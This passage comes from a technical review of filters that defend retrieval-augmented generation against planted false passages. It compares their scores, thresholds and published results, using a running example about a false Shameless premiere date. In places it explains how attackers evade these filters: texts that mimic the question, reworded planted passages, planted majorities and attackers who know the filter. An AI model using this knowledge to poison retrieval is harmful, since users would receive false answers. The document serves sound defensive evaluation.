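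Two per cent of a large collection is a lot of text. On Natural Questions the rate was 1.8%, or about 48,000 documents. Jin and colleagues argue that this does little harm because other documents usually contain the same information. The share of ordinary questions for which the system retrieved a correct document fell only from 66.0% to 65.7%. However, CleanBase removes similar documents together, so it may remove all three copies of an announcement even when no other page contains a particular fact from it.

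CleanBase also depends heavily on the encoder. On Natural Questions, it missed 9.6% of the texts from that attack with the default encoder and 92.6% with another common one.

Attackers can respond by planting fewer texts or making them less alike. This achieved little in RAGDefender's tests on MS MARCO, where the attack success rate stayed at or below 15% after rewording and other changes. But Jin and colleagues found that CleanBase's average miss rate rose from 5.7% to 20.3% when a language model rewrote the planted texts to differ from one another. Attackers with full knowledge of the filter and the retriever could raise it to 96.1%. Their attack was weaker than the original before any filtering, with an average success rate of 38.7% compared with 48.8%, but CleanBase only reduced that rate to 37.3%.

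### Contradiction graphs

ReliabilityRAG treats agreement between passages as a good sign. According to *BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the system has a language model answer the question from each passage separately, then builds a graph linking any two passages whose answers contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of passages with no links between them, known as a maximum independent set.

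This is the only filter in this group that compares what the passages claim. It is also slow because it needs an answer from every passage. Jin and colleagues measured 162.9 seconds per question, compared with 8.4 seconds without a filter and 19.9 seconds with TrustRAG.

### Five passages about *Shameless*

Suppose the retriever returns five passages for the *Shameless* question, and the planted ones give November 2018. The table shows what the published rules imply in three cases. In the first, two of the four honest passages give November 2017 and the other two give no date. In the third, the honest passages are copies of the same announcement. For CleanBase, assume the collection contains no other similar documents.

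| Filter | One planted, four varied honest | Four similar planted, one honest | One planted, four similar honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, first stage | Probably keeps all five | Removes the four planted | Removes the four honest |
| RAGDefender | Removes at least one, perhaps not the planted one | Removes the four planted | Removes the four honest |
| CleanBase | Keeps all five | Removes the four planted | Removes the four honest |
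| ReliabilityRAG | Removes the planted one | Removes the honest one | Removes the planted one |

ReliabilityRAG fails when planted passages outnumber the honest ones that give a date. If only one honest passage gave a date in the first column, two sets would tie for largest, one with each date, and the method would need another way to choose between them, such as the passages' rank.

The cluster filters can cope with a planted majority as long as its texts are similar. They often miss a single planted passage, because it has nothing to cluster with. They do even worse in the case in the third column, where they remove the near-identical honest passages and leave the model with only the false date. This case may not be rare, since news agencies, product manuals and press offices all produce near-identical honest text.

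Zhou and colleagues' tests of the first stage of TrustRAG, on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, fit this pattern. The attack success rate was between 2% and 19% when two or more of the five passages were planted, but 50% when only one was, compared with 73% with no defence. TrustRAG has a second stage for such cases, in which the model compares the passages with its own memory, and this lowered the rate to 9%. How well this stage protects depends on how accurate the model's memory is.

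A planted majority can also defeat cluster filters if it is varied or large enough. If the attacker words four passages differently, they may not form a tight cluster, and ReliabilityRAG would still keep the majority. In an extreme test of RAGDefender with 100 planted passages for every honest one, Kim and colleagues found that the attack success rate on one dataset rose to 82%, from 8% when there were as many honest passages as planted ones.

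### Passages that match the question too well

Unlike relevance filters, which remove the passages that match the question worst, several filters against planted text remove the closest matches, on the theory that an attacker wrote them to fit the question.

FilterRAG, from Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, has a small language model answer the question from each passage. It then counts how many words in the passage match a word in the question or in that answer, including words with similar meanings:

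Freq-Density = (number of matching words, counting repeats) / (number of different words in the passage).

By default, FilterRAG removes a passage that scores 0.2 or more. "Season 8 of Shameless came back in November 2018" has nine different words, and all except "in" match the question or the answer "November 2018", so it scores 8/9, or 0.89. The sentence with the true date scores the same. The sentence about the falcon should score near zero, so FilterRAG would keep it and remove the other two. If a relevance filter also ran, it would remove the falcon sentence, leaving no passages.

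Real passages are longer, which lowers the score. A passage with 100 different words that uses each of those eight matching words once would score 0.08, and FilterRAG would keep it. If it used each of them three times, it would score 0.24, and the filter would remove it.

BiRD, the filter that Gao and colleagues propose, looks at rankings. It retrieves 20 passages for the question, then uses each of them as a query in turn and compares the new ranking with the original one. The score is

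*S* = *r* / (1 − *ρ*),

where *r* is the passage's similarity to the question and *ρ* is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. BiRD removes passages that score above 2.5. A passage with a similarity of 0.8 fails if *ρ* is above 0.68, which means that searching for the passage gives much the same ranking as searching for the question. The correlation only covers passages that appear in both rankings. If there are just two of these, it can only be 1 or −1, so a chance agreement is enough to remove an honest passage.

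In tests on Natural Questions with the model Qwen2.5-7B and the retriever Contriever, BiRD reduced the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 89% to 16%. But when no passages were planted, it also reduced accuracy, from 77% to 62% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 87% to 79% with Llama-3.1-8B.

RAGuard's third test removes passages whose similarity to the question is in the top 2.5% of its random sample. Taken literally, this would remove almost everything the retriever returns, because the top 15 passages out of 2.7 million are bound to be more similar to the question than nearly all of 1,000 random texts. RAGuard's low false-removal rate suggests that its cut-off was higher in practice. It would be better to base the cut-off on passages known to answer similar questions.

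A system that uses both kinds of filter keeps only the passages that score in a middle band. Suppose it removes passages with a cosine similarity below 0.70 or above 0.90. The true passage about *Shameless* in the earlier example scored 0.87, so it would survive. But a fan site might have an FAQ entry that reads "When does season 8 of Shameless come back? Season 8 comes back in November 2017." This entry repeats the question word for word, so its similarity could easily be above 0.90. Its Freq-Density is 14/12, or 1.17, nearly six times FilterRAG's threshold. BiRD might remove it too, because searching for its text would return much the same passages as searching for the question. The entry also has the same structure as a PoisonedRAG text, which in its simplest form is the target question followed by a passage that argues for the attacker's answer.

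The same thing can happen to a forum thread with the question as its title, a short dictionary definition, or the one support page containing an error message the user pasted in. These passages are often the best ones in the collection. Edemacu and colleagues acknowledge that FilterRAG may remove honest text that closely matches the question, and they attribute most of its lost accuracy to removing clean text. With GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, it answered 75.6% of questions correctly, compared with 83.1% for a system with no planted text and no filter.

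An attacker can also write a passage whose similarity to the question falls within the band. The band has to include ordinary relevant passages for the system to answer from, and a planted passage about as similar to the question as those has a good chance of being retrieved with them. The upper limit restricts how closely an attacker can match a text to the question, which may reduce the number of planted passages that reach the model but does not keep them all out.

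A filter can discard fewer honest passages by treating a close match as one piece of evidence among several. Edemacu and colleagues did this with ML-FilterRAG, a small classifier trained on Freq-Density, perplexity and two other measurements. It raised accuracy in the same test from 75.6% to 81.1%. They trained the classifier on examples of the same attack they tested it on, so it may do less well against other attacks.

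## Setting the threshold

Even with a good score, a filter can work badly if its threshold is poorly chosen. Developers choose thresholds in five main ways. They copy a conventional value, take a percentile of the scores of honest passages, calibrate on passages known to be relevant, weigh the harm done by each of the two kinds of error, or compute a new threshold for every question.

### Conventional values

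Many published filters use a round number or a value from earlier work. Yoran and colleagues' entailment filter uses 0.5, and RA-RAG uses 0.1 because that value had worked best on news articles. Reusing a threshold only makes sense if the scores mean the same thing in the new system, and cosine similarities often don't. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applies a similarity threshold of 0.3 when retrieving documents. That threshold would remove almost nothing with BGE embeddings, whose similarities fall roughly between 0.6 and 1.

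A threshold of 0.5 is well justified when the score is the probability that a passage is bad and missing a bad passage does as much harm as removing a good one. Removing every passage that scores 0.5 or higher then minimises the expected harm. An entailment score isn't that probability, because a passage that fails to support an answer may be harmless.

To test how fixed thresholds perform on different collections, Kumar and Sahaym ran the first stage of TrustRAG on four of them with its two published values, 0.88 and 0.25. It removed 1.4% of honest passages from a set of medical abstracts, about 15% from both legal contracts and Natural Questions, and 66.5% from financial documents. It missed fewer than 1% of the planted passages in every collection, so a developer who checked only the miss rate would not have noticed the loss of honest passages. They also tested a contradiction filter modelled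 on ReliabilityRAG, which linked two passages when the probability of a contradiction passed 0.5. Across the four collections, it removed between 18.5% and 53.2% of honest passages and still missed at least 79% of the planted ones.

Relevance filters have the same problem. Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, cut retrieved documents into snippets of about 500 characters and tried fixed cosine thresholds on NeuCLIR, a retrieval test collection. On average, a threshold of 0.50 kept 76% of the relevant snippets, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across queries, and a threshold of 0.60 kept 43%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Raising the threshold by 0.1 therefore lost a third of all the relevant snippets.

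Keeping a fixed number of snippets for each query was no safer. The top 30 included 76% of the relevant snippets, and the top 25 included 68%.

### A percentile of honest scores

A developer can score a sample of honest passages and set the threshold so that the filter would remove a chosen share of them. If high scores are suspicious and the target is 1%, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the sample's scores. The chosen share is the nominal false-removal rate, and the share of new honest passages that the filter removes is the realised rate. The two should be close if the sample is large, contains no planted text and resembles the honest passages the filter will score later.

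Kumar and Sahaym compared the two rates for three filters on the same four collections:

| Filter | Nominal rate | Average realised rate | Range across collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1% | 0.3% | 0% to 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 10% | 9.8% | 6.5% to 11.5% |
| DRS | 1% | 10.3% | 3.5% to 15.4% |

RAGuard's 10% is the sum of the limits for its three tests, which remove up to 5%, 2.5% and 2.5% of honest passages. Some passages fail more than one test, so the sum is an upper limit on the nominal rate. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated RAGuard on honest passages that the retriever had returned for other questions. Calibrating on random text would have made the similarity test far too strict.

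Small samples explain some of the gap between nominal and realised rates. For perplexity and RAGuard, the sample had at most 200 passages, so the 99th percentile was simply the second-highest score. Suppose the 200 passages are independent and come from the same population as the new ones. The false-removal rate above the second-highest score then averages 2/201, or about 1%, but it varies from sample to sample. The chance that it exceeds 2% is the chance that at most one of the 200 passages falls in the top 2% of the population:

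0.98<sup>200</sup> + 200 × 0.02 × 0.98<sup>199</sup> ≈ 0.09.

By the same reasoning, the rate falls below 0.3% about 12% of the time, so the perplexity result could be chance. A rate above 10% would almost never happen by chance, and DRS had a larger sample. Its calibration passages must have differed from the ones it scored later, or been far from independent of each other.

The passages Kumar and Sahaym used to set the threshold may differ from those the filter later scored. They took the top 50 passages for each of 20 questions, used half of the passages to find the directions in which clean text hardly varies, and set the threshold on the other half. For new questions, the filter scored only the top ten passages, which may occupy different positions in the vector space from those ranked eleventh to fiftieth. Twenty questions also cover few subjects, so passages on other subjects may vary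 a good deal along directions in which the sample hardly varies.

An earlier version of their DRS test, which they withdrew, missed its nominal rate by much more. The rate was set at 1%, but the filter removed between 52% and 98.5% of honest passages. They had calibrated it on 199 documents, although each embedding had 384 numbers. A developer can catch such a failure by holding back some honest passages, from different questions, and counting how many the finished filter removes.

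A false-removal rate can be too high even when it is measured accurately. If a filter scores ten honest passages per question and removals are independent, a false-removal rate of 10% means it removes at least one of them for 65% of questions. At a rate of 1%, this happens for just under 10% of questions.

Setting the threshold at a percentile also doesn't control the miss rate, because the developer never looks at a planted passage. The perplexity filter stayed below its nominal rate on every collection, but it missed 6.2% of planted passages in the medical abstracts, 55.1% in the contracts, and all of them in the other two collections.

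### Conformal calibration

The percentile method treats all honest passages alike, so the filter can meet its target and still lose most of the relevant ones. Conformal calibration, which comes from a branch of statistics called conformal prediction, instead controls coverage, the share of relevant passages that the filter keeps. The developer collects passages known to be relevant to their questions and chooses *α*, the share of such passages that the filter may lose.

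Chakraborty and colleagues use a score *A* that is low for relevant passages, such as 1 minus the cosine similarity. With *n* relevant calibration passages, the threshold is

*τ* = the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉-th smallest of their *n* scores,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The filter keeps a new passage if its score is at most *τ*.

Suppose there are 19 relevant calibration passages and we tolerate losing 10% of relevant passages. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If the three largest scores are 0.41, 0.44 and 0.58, the threshold is 0.44, and the filter keeps passages with a cosine similarity of at least 1 − 0.44 = 0.56.

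This works because a new relevant passage from the same source as the 19 is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all of them are sorted by score. The filter keeps it if it lands in one of the first 18 places, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. The scores can have any distribution and don't have to be probabilities. However, the new passage must be exchangeable with the calibration passages, which means that no ordering of the 20 is more likely than another.

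The formula also determines how many labelled passages a developer needs. With 19 passages and a tolerated loss of 5%, the threshold is the 19th smallest score, which is the largest. With a tolerated loss of 4%, the threshold would be the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which doesn't exist, so the filter has to keep everything. A tolerated loss of 1% requires at least 99 relevant passages.

A larger calibration set also makes the result more predictable. The 90% is an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. With 19 passages, about 8% of those sets would give a threshold that keeps fewer than 80% of relevant passages in the long run. With 999, the threshold will usually keep between 88% and 92%.

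Chakraborty and colleagues calibrated on 1,440 snippets from NeuCLIR and tested on 740 from different topics, then did the same with a second collection. They tried two scores, one based on embeddings and the other on GPT-4o's rating of each snippet from 0 to 1. Both met or slightly exceeded the coverage target at every tolerated loss tested, from 5% to 40%. The table shows how much context each filter removed on NeuCLIR and the quality of the answers, measured by an F1 score that compares each answer with facts listed by human assessors. With no filter, the F1 score was 0.69.

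| Tolerated loss | Embedding score: F1 | Context removed | GPT-4o score: F1 | Context removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.72 | 22.2% | 0.71 | 46.5% |
| 10% | 0.70 | 35.0% | 0.70 | 58.0% |
| 20% | 0.68 | 52.8% | 0.68 | 57.8% |

The gains at 5% and 10% are statistically significant and the losses at 20% are not, but all of them are small. The GPT-4o filter removed almost the same amount of context at 10% and 20%, yet its F1 score differed by 0.02, so part of these differences may be noise. The clearer benefit is that the system could drop a third to a half of its context with little effect on the answers.

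The GPT-4o filter removed about the same amount at both settings because its ratings took only a few distinct values. When many snippets share the score at the threshold, the filter keeps all of them, and its coverage exceeds the target. The embedding score varied more smoothly, and its coverage stayed closer to the target.

A calibrated threshold is still one number applied to every question. The 90% is an average over relevant passages, so the filter can keep all of them for one question and half of them for another, just as a fixed cosine threshold can. With a 10% tolerated loss, the embedding filter removed 35% of the context, the same amount as the fixed threshold of 0.50. If both used the same embeddings, the two thresholds must have been close, but the reported coverage was about 90% for the calibrated threshold and 76% for the fixed one. Part of this difference might be because one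 figure was averaged over queries and the other over snippets.

The guarantee applies to any passage labelled relevant. Chakraborty and colleagues used Llama 3.3-70B to label each snippet by whether it supported the query, and checked a tenth of the labels by hand. A model with those instructions would probably label the false passage about *Shameless* relevant, so that passage would be among those the filter is calibrated to keep.

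A developer could instead label only true passages as relevant. The guarantee would then cover true passages, but it would not limit how many false ones the filter keeps, and even a filter that keeps every passage would meet any coverage target.

One can also reverse the procedure and calibrate on planted passages, so that the filter misses at most 10% of them. This works only if future planted passages are exchangeable with the ones in the sample, and an attacker has no reason to keep them exchangeable.

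Even without an attacker, calibration data goes out of date when users ask about new subjects or the developer changes the collection or the retriever. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, studied this weakness in a related filter, which divides a finished answer into claims, scores each one and removes those below a calibrated threshold. The aim is that, with a chosen probability, all the remaining claims are correct. The guarantee failed when the type of data changed or distractors were present, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the calibration data has to match the conditions of use closely. Passage filters also assume this match, so they are probably vulnerable too.

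A claim filter can also meet its statistical target without being useful, because an answer with no claims left counts as correct. Rehman and Yeh applied one to questions that took several rounds of retrieval. With a target of 95%, 95.8% to 97.2% of answers contained no unsupported claims, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% before filtering. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the answers empty.

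Their calibration sets were small, which may have made this worse. With 30 examples and a 5% tolerated error, the formula gives 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30. The threshold is therefore the highest of the 30 calibration scores, so one answer with a false but high-scoring claim can determine how strict the filter is for every other answer.

### Weighing the costs of the two errors

None of these methods accounts for how much harm each error does. Letting through a planted passage about a drug dose could do far more harm than discarding one good passage among ten, while on a trivia site the two errors might matter about equally. If the score is the probability *p* that a passage is bad, the developer can derive the threshold from the harm each error does.

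Let *C*<sub>miss</sub> be the cost of keeping a bad passage and *C*<sub>removal</sub> the cost of removing an honest one. Keeping a passage has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub>, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>removal</sub>. The filter should remove the passage when

(1 − *p*) *C*<sub>removal</sub> ≤ *p* *C*<sub>miss</sub>.

Dividing both sides by *C*<sub>removal</sub> and writing *r* for *C*<sub>miss</sub>/*C*<sub>removal</sub> gives 1 − *p* ≤ *rp*, or

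*p* ≥ 1/(1 + *r*).

If the two errors are equally harmful, *r* is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 10 times as harmful as the other error, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091. If it is 20 times as harmful, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. The filter should keep a passage with an 8% chance of being bad if *r* is 10, but remove it if *r* is 20.

Choosing *r* is a judgement about how the system will be used, and *r* cannot be calculated from the filter's data. One way to choose it is to ask how many honest passages are worth losing to stop one bad passage. At *r* = 20, the filter removes up to 20 honest passages for each bad one among passages scoring at the threshold.

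A filter may also be able to send a passage to a person for review. Suppose that removing an honest passage has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 10 and a review has a loss of 0.2, and let *p* be the probability that a passage is bad. Keeping the passage has the lowest expected loss when 10*p* is below 0.2, so the filter keeps passages with *p* below 0.02. Removing it has the lowest expected loss when 1 − *p* is below 0.2, so the filter removes passages with *p* above 0.8. It sends everything in between for review, which could be a lot of passages unless most of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

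The derivation treats each passage separately and counts all errors of the same type as equally harmful. In practice, the harm from removing a passage depends on what else is in the context, so *r* can only reflect an average.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities. Among passages with a score of 0.2, about one in five must actually be bad. This may be true on the data used to train the filter and false in use, because the probability depends on the base rate. If the filter learned at a base rate of *π*<sub>0</sub> and runs at *π*<sub>1</sub>, and nothing else has changed, the correct odds are

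new odds = old odds × [*π*<sub>1</sub>/(1 − *π*<sub>1</sub>)] / [*π*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *π*<sub>0</sub>)],

where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). Kumar and Sahaym calibrated a filter of their own on passages of which 34.3% were planted, then ran it where the planted share was between 9.0% and 74.6%. For a passage with a score of 0.30, the formula gives:

| Planted share in use | Correct probability | Best decision at *r* = 1 | Best decision at *r* = 10 |
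|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0% | 7.5% | Keep | Keep |
| 34.3% | 30.0% | Keep | Remove |
| 74.6% | 70.7% | Remove | Remove |

A filter that uses the 0.30 without adjusting it for the share of planted passages keeps the passage at *r* = 1 and removes it at *r* = 10. Keeping it at *r* = 1 is wrong when most passages are planted, and removing it at *r* = 10 is wrong when few are.

The error is larger at the base rates an ordinary system probably has. If one passage in a thousand is planted and *r* is 10, the filter should remove only passages that score at least 0.98. Without the correction, it would remove every passage that scores at least 0.091, and nearly all of those could be honest.

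Correcting the base rate is not always enough. When Kumar and Sahaym did so, the total penalty for errors stayed the same on medical and financial text and rose from 200 to 325 on legal text. The formula assumes that the wrong base rate is the only source of error in the filter's scores. If planted or honest passages differ from those in training, the scores are wrong in other ways too, and a threshold calibrated on one style of planted text can fail on another.

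The rule helped in some tests. On one set of contracts, replacing a threshold of 0.5 with the cost-based one lowered the miss rate from 6.3% to 3.6% and raised the false-removal rate from 4.1% to 8.1%. Because misses were weighted more heavily than false removals, the total cost per thousand questions fell from 4,195 to 2,585. But in 12 of 26 combinations of collection and attack, the cost-based threshold, a version adjusted for each source's record and a threshold of 0.5 led to the same decision on every passage. Nearly all the scores in those combinations were close to 0 or 1, so no passage scored between the thresholds.

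### A new threshold for each question

A threshold that suits questions whose retrieved passages all score high may remove every passage for questions whose passages all score low. Several filters therefore compute a separate threshold for each question from the scores of its retrieved passages, which requires no calibration data.

MAIN-RAG keeps passages whose scores are at or above the average. Chang and colleagues chose this rule after finding that relevant passages tended to have high, closely grouped scores, while the scores of irrelevant passages were more spread out. They also tried lowering the threshold by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 standard deviations. With Mistral-7B, none of these changes altered accuracy by more than 1.2 percentage points on any of three benchmarks. With Llama-3-8B, the differences were just as small on two benchmarks, but lowering the threshold reduced accuracy on school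 science questions by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

The order of the passages sometimes mattered more than the threshold. Putting the highest-scoring passage last instead of first lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on PopQA from 58.9% to 53.5%.

Lee and colleagues use the mean minus half a standard deviation. Their rule always keeps at least two passages, and they reserve it for models whose scores depend strongly on their written reasoning. The table compares both rules with a fixed threshold of 3, for scores from 0 to 5:

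| Scores of the five passages | Fixed threshold keeps | Mean keeps | Mean minus half a deviation keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 4, 1, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

All the rules give the same result when the set contains both good and bad passages. The two relative rules remove some passages even when all of them are good, and keep the best ones even when all of them are bad.

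Chang and colleagues give an example of the last problem. When asked for Arcangelo Ghisleri's occupation, MAIN-RAG computed a threshold of 0.49 and kept passages about the archangel Michael, two painters and a baroque composer. The model answered that Ghisleri was a geographer, writer and politician, but the expected answer was journalist. A fixed threshold would not necessarily have been better. For a question about the capital of Gmina Czorsztyn, a Polish district, the average score was −8.4, which means odds of more than 4,000 to one that the judge would answer "No". Yet one of the passages MAIN-RAG kept mentioned Maniowy, the correct answer, and the model gave it.

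The fourth row of the table shows a different weakness. Suppose the two passages with a score of 5 are planted and the other three are honest. The planted passages raise the mean to 4.2, so the mean rule keeps only those two. With a threshold fixed in advance, planted passages cannot affect whether an honest one stays unless they change its score.

RAGSentinel assumes that most of the retrieved passages are honest. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, run a separate encoder on the question alone and then on the question with each passage, and measure how the passage changes the encoder's internal state. After subtracting the change that the passages have in common, they give each passage a distance *d* from the majority. The threshold is a radius around the majority:

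radius = [1 + 1/(1 + *σ*)] × *R*.

*R* is the smallest distance within which at least half of the passages lie, and *σ* measures how spread out the distances are. The radius is close to 2*R* when the distances are similar and shrinks towards *R* as they spread out.

Suppose five passages have distances of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90. *R* is 0.15, *σ* is about 0.33 and the radius is 0.26, so four passages fall inside it. RAGSentinel then sorts these four and keeps at most half of the number retrieved, rounded up, which leaves three. For any set of distances, the radius is at least *R*, so at least half of the passages fall inside it and the last step cuts them back to half. By the published formulas, the radius therefore has no effect on which passages reach the model.

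In practice, RAGSentinel keeps the half of the passages nearest to the majority. If no passages are planted, it removes five honest passages out of ten. If most are planted, it probably measures distance from the attacker's passages. Quan and colleagues prove that the method keeps only honest passages when fewer than half are planted and the planted ones are far enough from the honest ones. The original PoisonedRAG attack breaks the first condition when the retriever returns five passages, because all five are planted for most targeted questions.

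GuardRAG sets a threshold on the distance between passages. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, retrieve ten passages, drop near-duplicates, and group the rest by merging the closest passages and groups until no two are closer on average than the threshold. The filter then removes one group of three or more passages, choosing the one that best combines similarity to the question, size and compactness. It chooses the threshold as follows:

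1. It finds the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour.
2. It sorts these distances and looks for the largest gap between two consecutive values.
3. It sets the threshold at the middle of that gap.
4. If the result is above 0.702, it sets the threshold to zero, so no groups form and the filter removes nothing.

The upper limit comes from the average distance between clean passages retrieved for 300 questions. In one example, five planted passages about the footballer Peter Schmeichel had nearest-neighbour distances between 0.319 and 0.362, while the other five passages had distances of at least 0.611. With the threshold at 0.486, the planted passages formed a group by themselves, and the filter removed exactly those five.

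Jiao and colleagues compared this rule with three fixed thresholds, with five planted passages for each question:

| Threshold | HotpotQA: planted removed | Honest removed | Natural Questions: planted removed | Honest removed | MS MARCO: planted removed | Honest removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 54% | 0% | 48% | 0% | 18% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2% | 64% | 0% | 63% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 89% | 12% | 85% | 8% | 83% | 24% |
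| Per question | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% | 95% | 10% |

On MS MARCO, raising the fixed threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 removed 83% of planted passages instead of 18%, but also 24% of honest passages instead of 7%. The per-question threshold did better than 0.6 on both measures for all three datasets. The comparison would be more convincing if it included fixed thresholds above 0.6, since the per-question threshold averaged about 0.67 in a separate test with no planted passages.

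The largest gap can separate an irrelevant passage from the rest, rather than planted passages from honest ones. For a question about which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, five planted passages named Montgomery County and four honest ones named Lehigh County. These nine were fairly close to one another, and the tenth was an advertisement for rented flats. The largest gap was between the advertisement and the other nine, which put the threshold at 0.697, just below the upper limit. GuardRAG removed all nine passages about the county and kept the advertisement. The model still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from memory.

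Correct passages that resemble one another cause similar trouble. With clean retrieval, GuardRAG removed 11.4% of the passages, and the model answered 90% of questions correctly. When Jiao and colleagues added reworded versions of correct passages, the filter removed 35.6% and accuracy fell to 72%. The average threshold rose only from 0.675 to 0.678, so the rule did not adapt to the added similarity between passages.

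A threshold computed only from one set of passages can be used to pick out those that differ from the rest, but not to tell whether the whole set is good or bad. GuardRAG's upper limit partly solves this because it comes from other questions. A relevance filter could do something similar by keeping a passage only if it scores above both the average for its question and a minimum calibrated on passages known to be relevant. This minimum might reject all the passages about archangels and painters, but a set of uniformly good passages would still lose those below its average.

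## What a stricter threshold does to right and wrong answers

A stricter filter prevents some wrong answers but also loses some right ones, and two studies measured both effects. Hwang and colleagues ran RA-RAG's answer filter at three thresholds, and Yoran and colleagues compared their entailment filter with no filter.

### RA-RAG's filter at three thresholds

RA-RAG's filter replaces poorly supported answers with "I don't know". Its usual threshold is an AlignScore of 0.1, and Hwang and colleagues also tried 0.5 and 0.8. They took 1,600 questions from each of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They used only single-step questions from HotpotQA, which is known for questions that take several steps.

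Each question set had one artificial source, which contained relevant passages for about half of the questions. Those passages were true for about half of the questions they covered. The published percentages fit 387 questions with factual passages, 396 with false ones and 817 with only irrelevant ones, a total of 1,600. GPT-4o-mini wrote three passages for each question that had relevant ones. The factual passages paraphrased Wikipedia, and the false passages for a question all supported the same wrong answer. The model answering the questions therefore never received both true and false relevant passages for the same question.

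These are the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct when the passages were relevant:

| Question set | Threshold | Factual passages: correct | Factual passages: "I don't know" | False passages: misinformation-driven error | False passages: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No filter | 80.4% | 2.3% | 87.6% | 1.0% |
| | 0.1 | 76.7% | 6.2% | 86.9% | 4.5% |
| | 0.5 | 72.6% | 11.9% | 84.6% | 7.8% |
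| | 0.8 | 68.2% | 17.6% | 82.3% | 10.9% |
| TriviaQA | No filter | 96.4% | 0.3% | 75.8% | 4.8% |
| | 0.1 | 94.3% | 2.6% | 71.0% | 13.9% |
| | 0.5 | 89.4% | 8.0% | 66.7% | 20.2% |
| | 0.8 | 84.5% | 13.4% | 62.1% | 25.8% |
| HotpotQA | No filter | 83.0% | 0.3% | 65.4% | 8.6% |
| | 0.1 | 76.0% | 9.3% | 54.5% | 26.0% |
| | 0.5 | 66.9% | 20.9% | 45.5% | 41.2% |
| | 0.8 | 58.7% | 31.0% | 35.6% | 55.1% |

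On Natural Questions, the strictest setting removed 47 right answers (15% of all right answers) from the 387 questions with factual passages, but only 21 misinformation-driven errors (6% of all such errors) from the 396 with false passages. This was worse than discarding answers at random. The same setting removed 12% of the right answers and 18% of the errors on TriviaQA, and 29% of the right answers and 46% of the errors on HotpotQA. Even on HotpotQA, more than a third of the questions with false passages still got the false answer.

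AlignScore measures how well the passages support an answer, and the false passages supported the false answers. A stricter threshold therefore mostly removes answers that are loosely worded or that the passages only imply, whether or not they are true. It also removes the answers that the model gave from memory, contradicting the false passages. On Natural Questions, for questions with false passages, misinformation-driven errors made up 89% of the model's answers without a filter and 92% of those that remained at a threshold of 0.8.

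GPT-4o-mini gave similar results. When the threshold went from no filter to 0.8, its right answers on factual passages fell from 78.6% to 67.7% on Natural Questions, from 96.6% to 84.8% on TriviaQA and from 86.3% to 59.7% on HotpotQA. Its misinformation-driven errors fell from 88.6% to 83.1% on Natural Questions, from 68.4% to 59.1% on TriviaQA and from 63.4% to 36.1% on HotpotQA. Phi3-mini, a smaller model, followed the same pattern on HotpotQA, where right answers fell from 84.0% to 58.9% and misinformation-driven errors from 74.2% to 37.6%.

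### Off-topic passages and answers from memory

The filter had a much larger effect when the passages were irrelevant. Those passages could not support an answer, so any answer the model gave came from its memory or was invented.

| Question set | Threshold | Llama3-8B: correct | Llama3-8B: invented | GPT-4o-mini: correct | GPT-4o-mini: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No filter | 4.5% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
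| | 0.1 | 1.8% | 6.9% | 0.9% | 4.0% |
| | 0.8 | 1.0% | 4.2% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| TriviaQA | No filter | 26.1% | 22.9% | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| | 0.1 | 4.2% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| | 0.8 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| HotpotQA | No filter | 14.7% | 27.3% | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| | 0.1 | 2.2% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| | 0.8 | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 2.4% |

With Llama3-8B, the loosest threshold, 0.1, achieved 76% to 84% of the reduction in invented answers that a threshold of 0.8 did, and it lost far fewer right answers when the passages were factual.

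The filter helps less when the model already declines to answer. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini said "I don't know" to 88% of these questions without any filter, compared with 51% for Llama3-8B. When GPT-4o-mini did answer, it was usually right. The threshold of 0.1 removed 59 of its right answers and 15 invented ones, or about four right answers for each error avoided. For Llama3-8B, the ratio was about 1.2 to one.

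RA-RAG accepts this loss because answers from memory would distort its ratings of the sources. Hwang and colleagues tested this with one mostly truthful source and four mostly false ones that rarely had anything relevant. The system answered 49.0% of TriviaQA questions correctly without the filter and 53.7% with it, close to the 54.1% that the system achieved when given each source's true reliability. The filter can therefore lower the accuracy of each source's answers and still improve the combined answer.

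### How much misinformation justifies a strict setting

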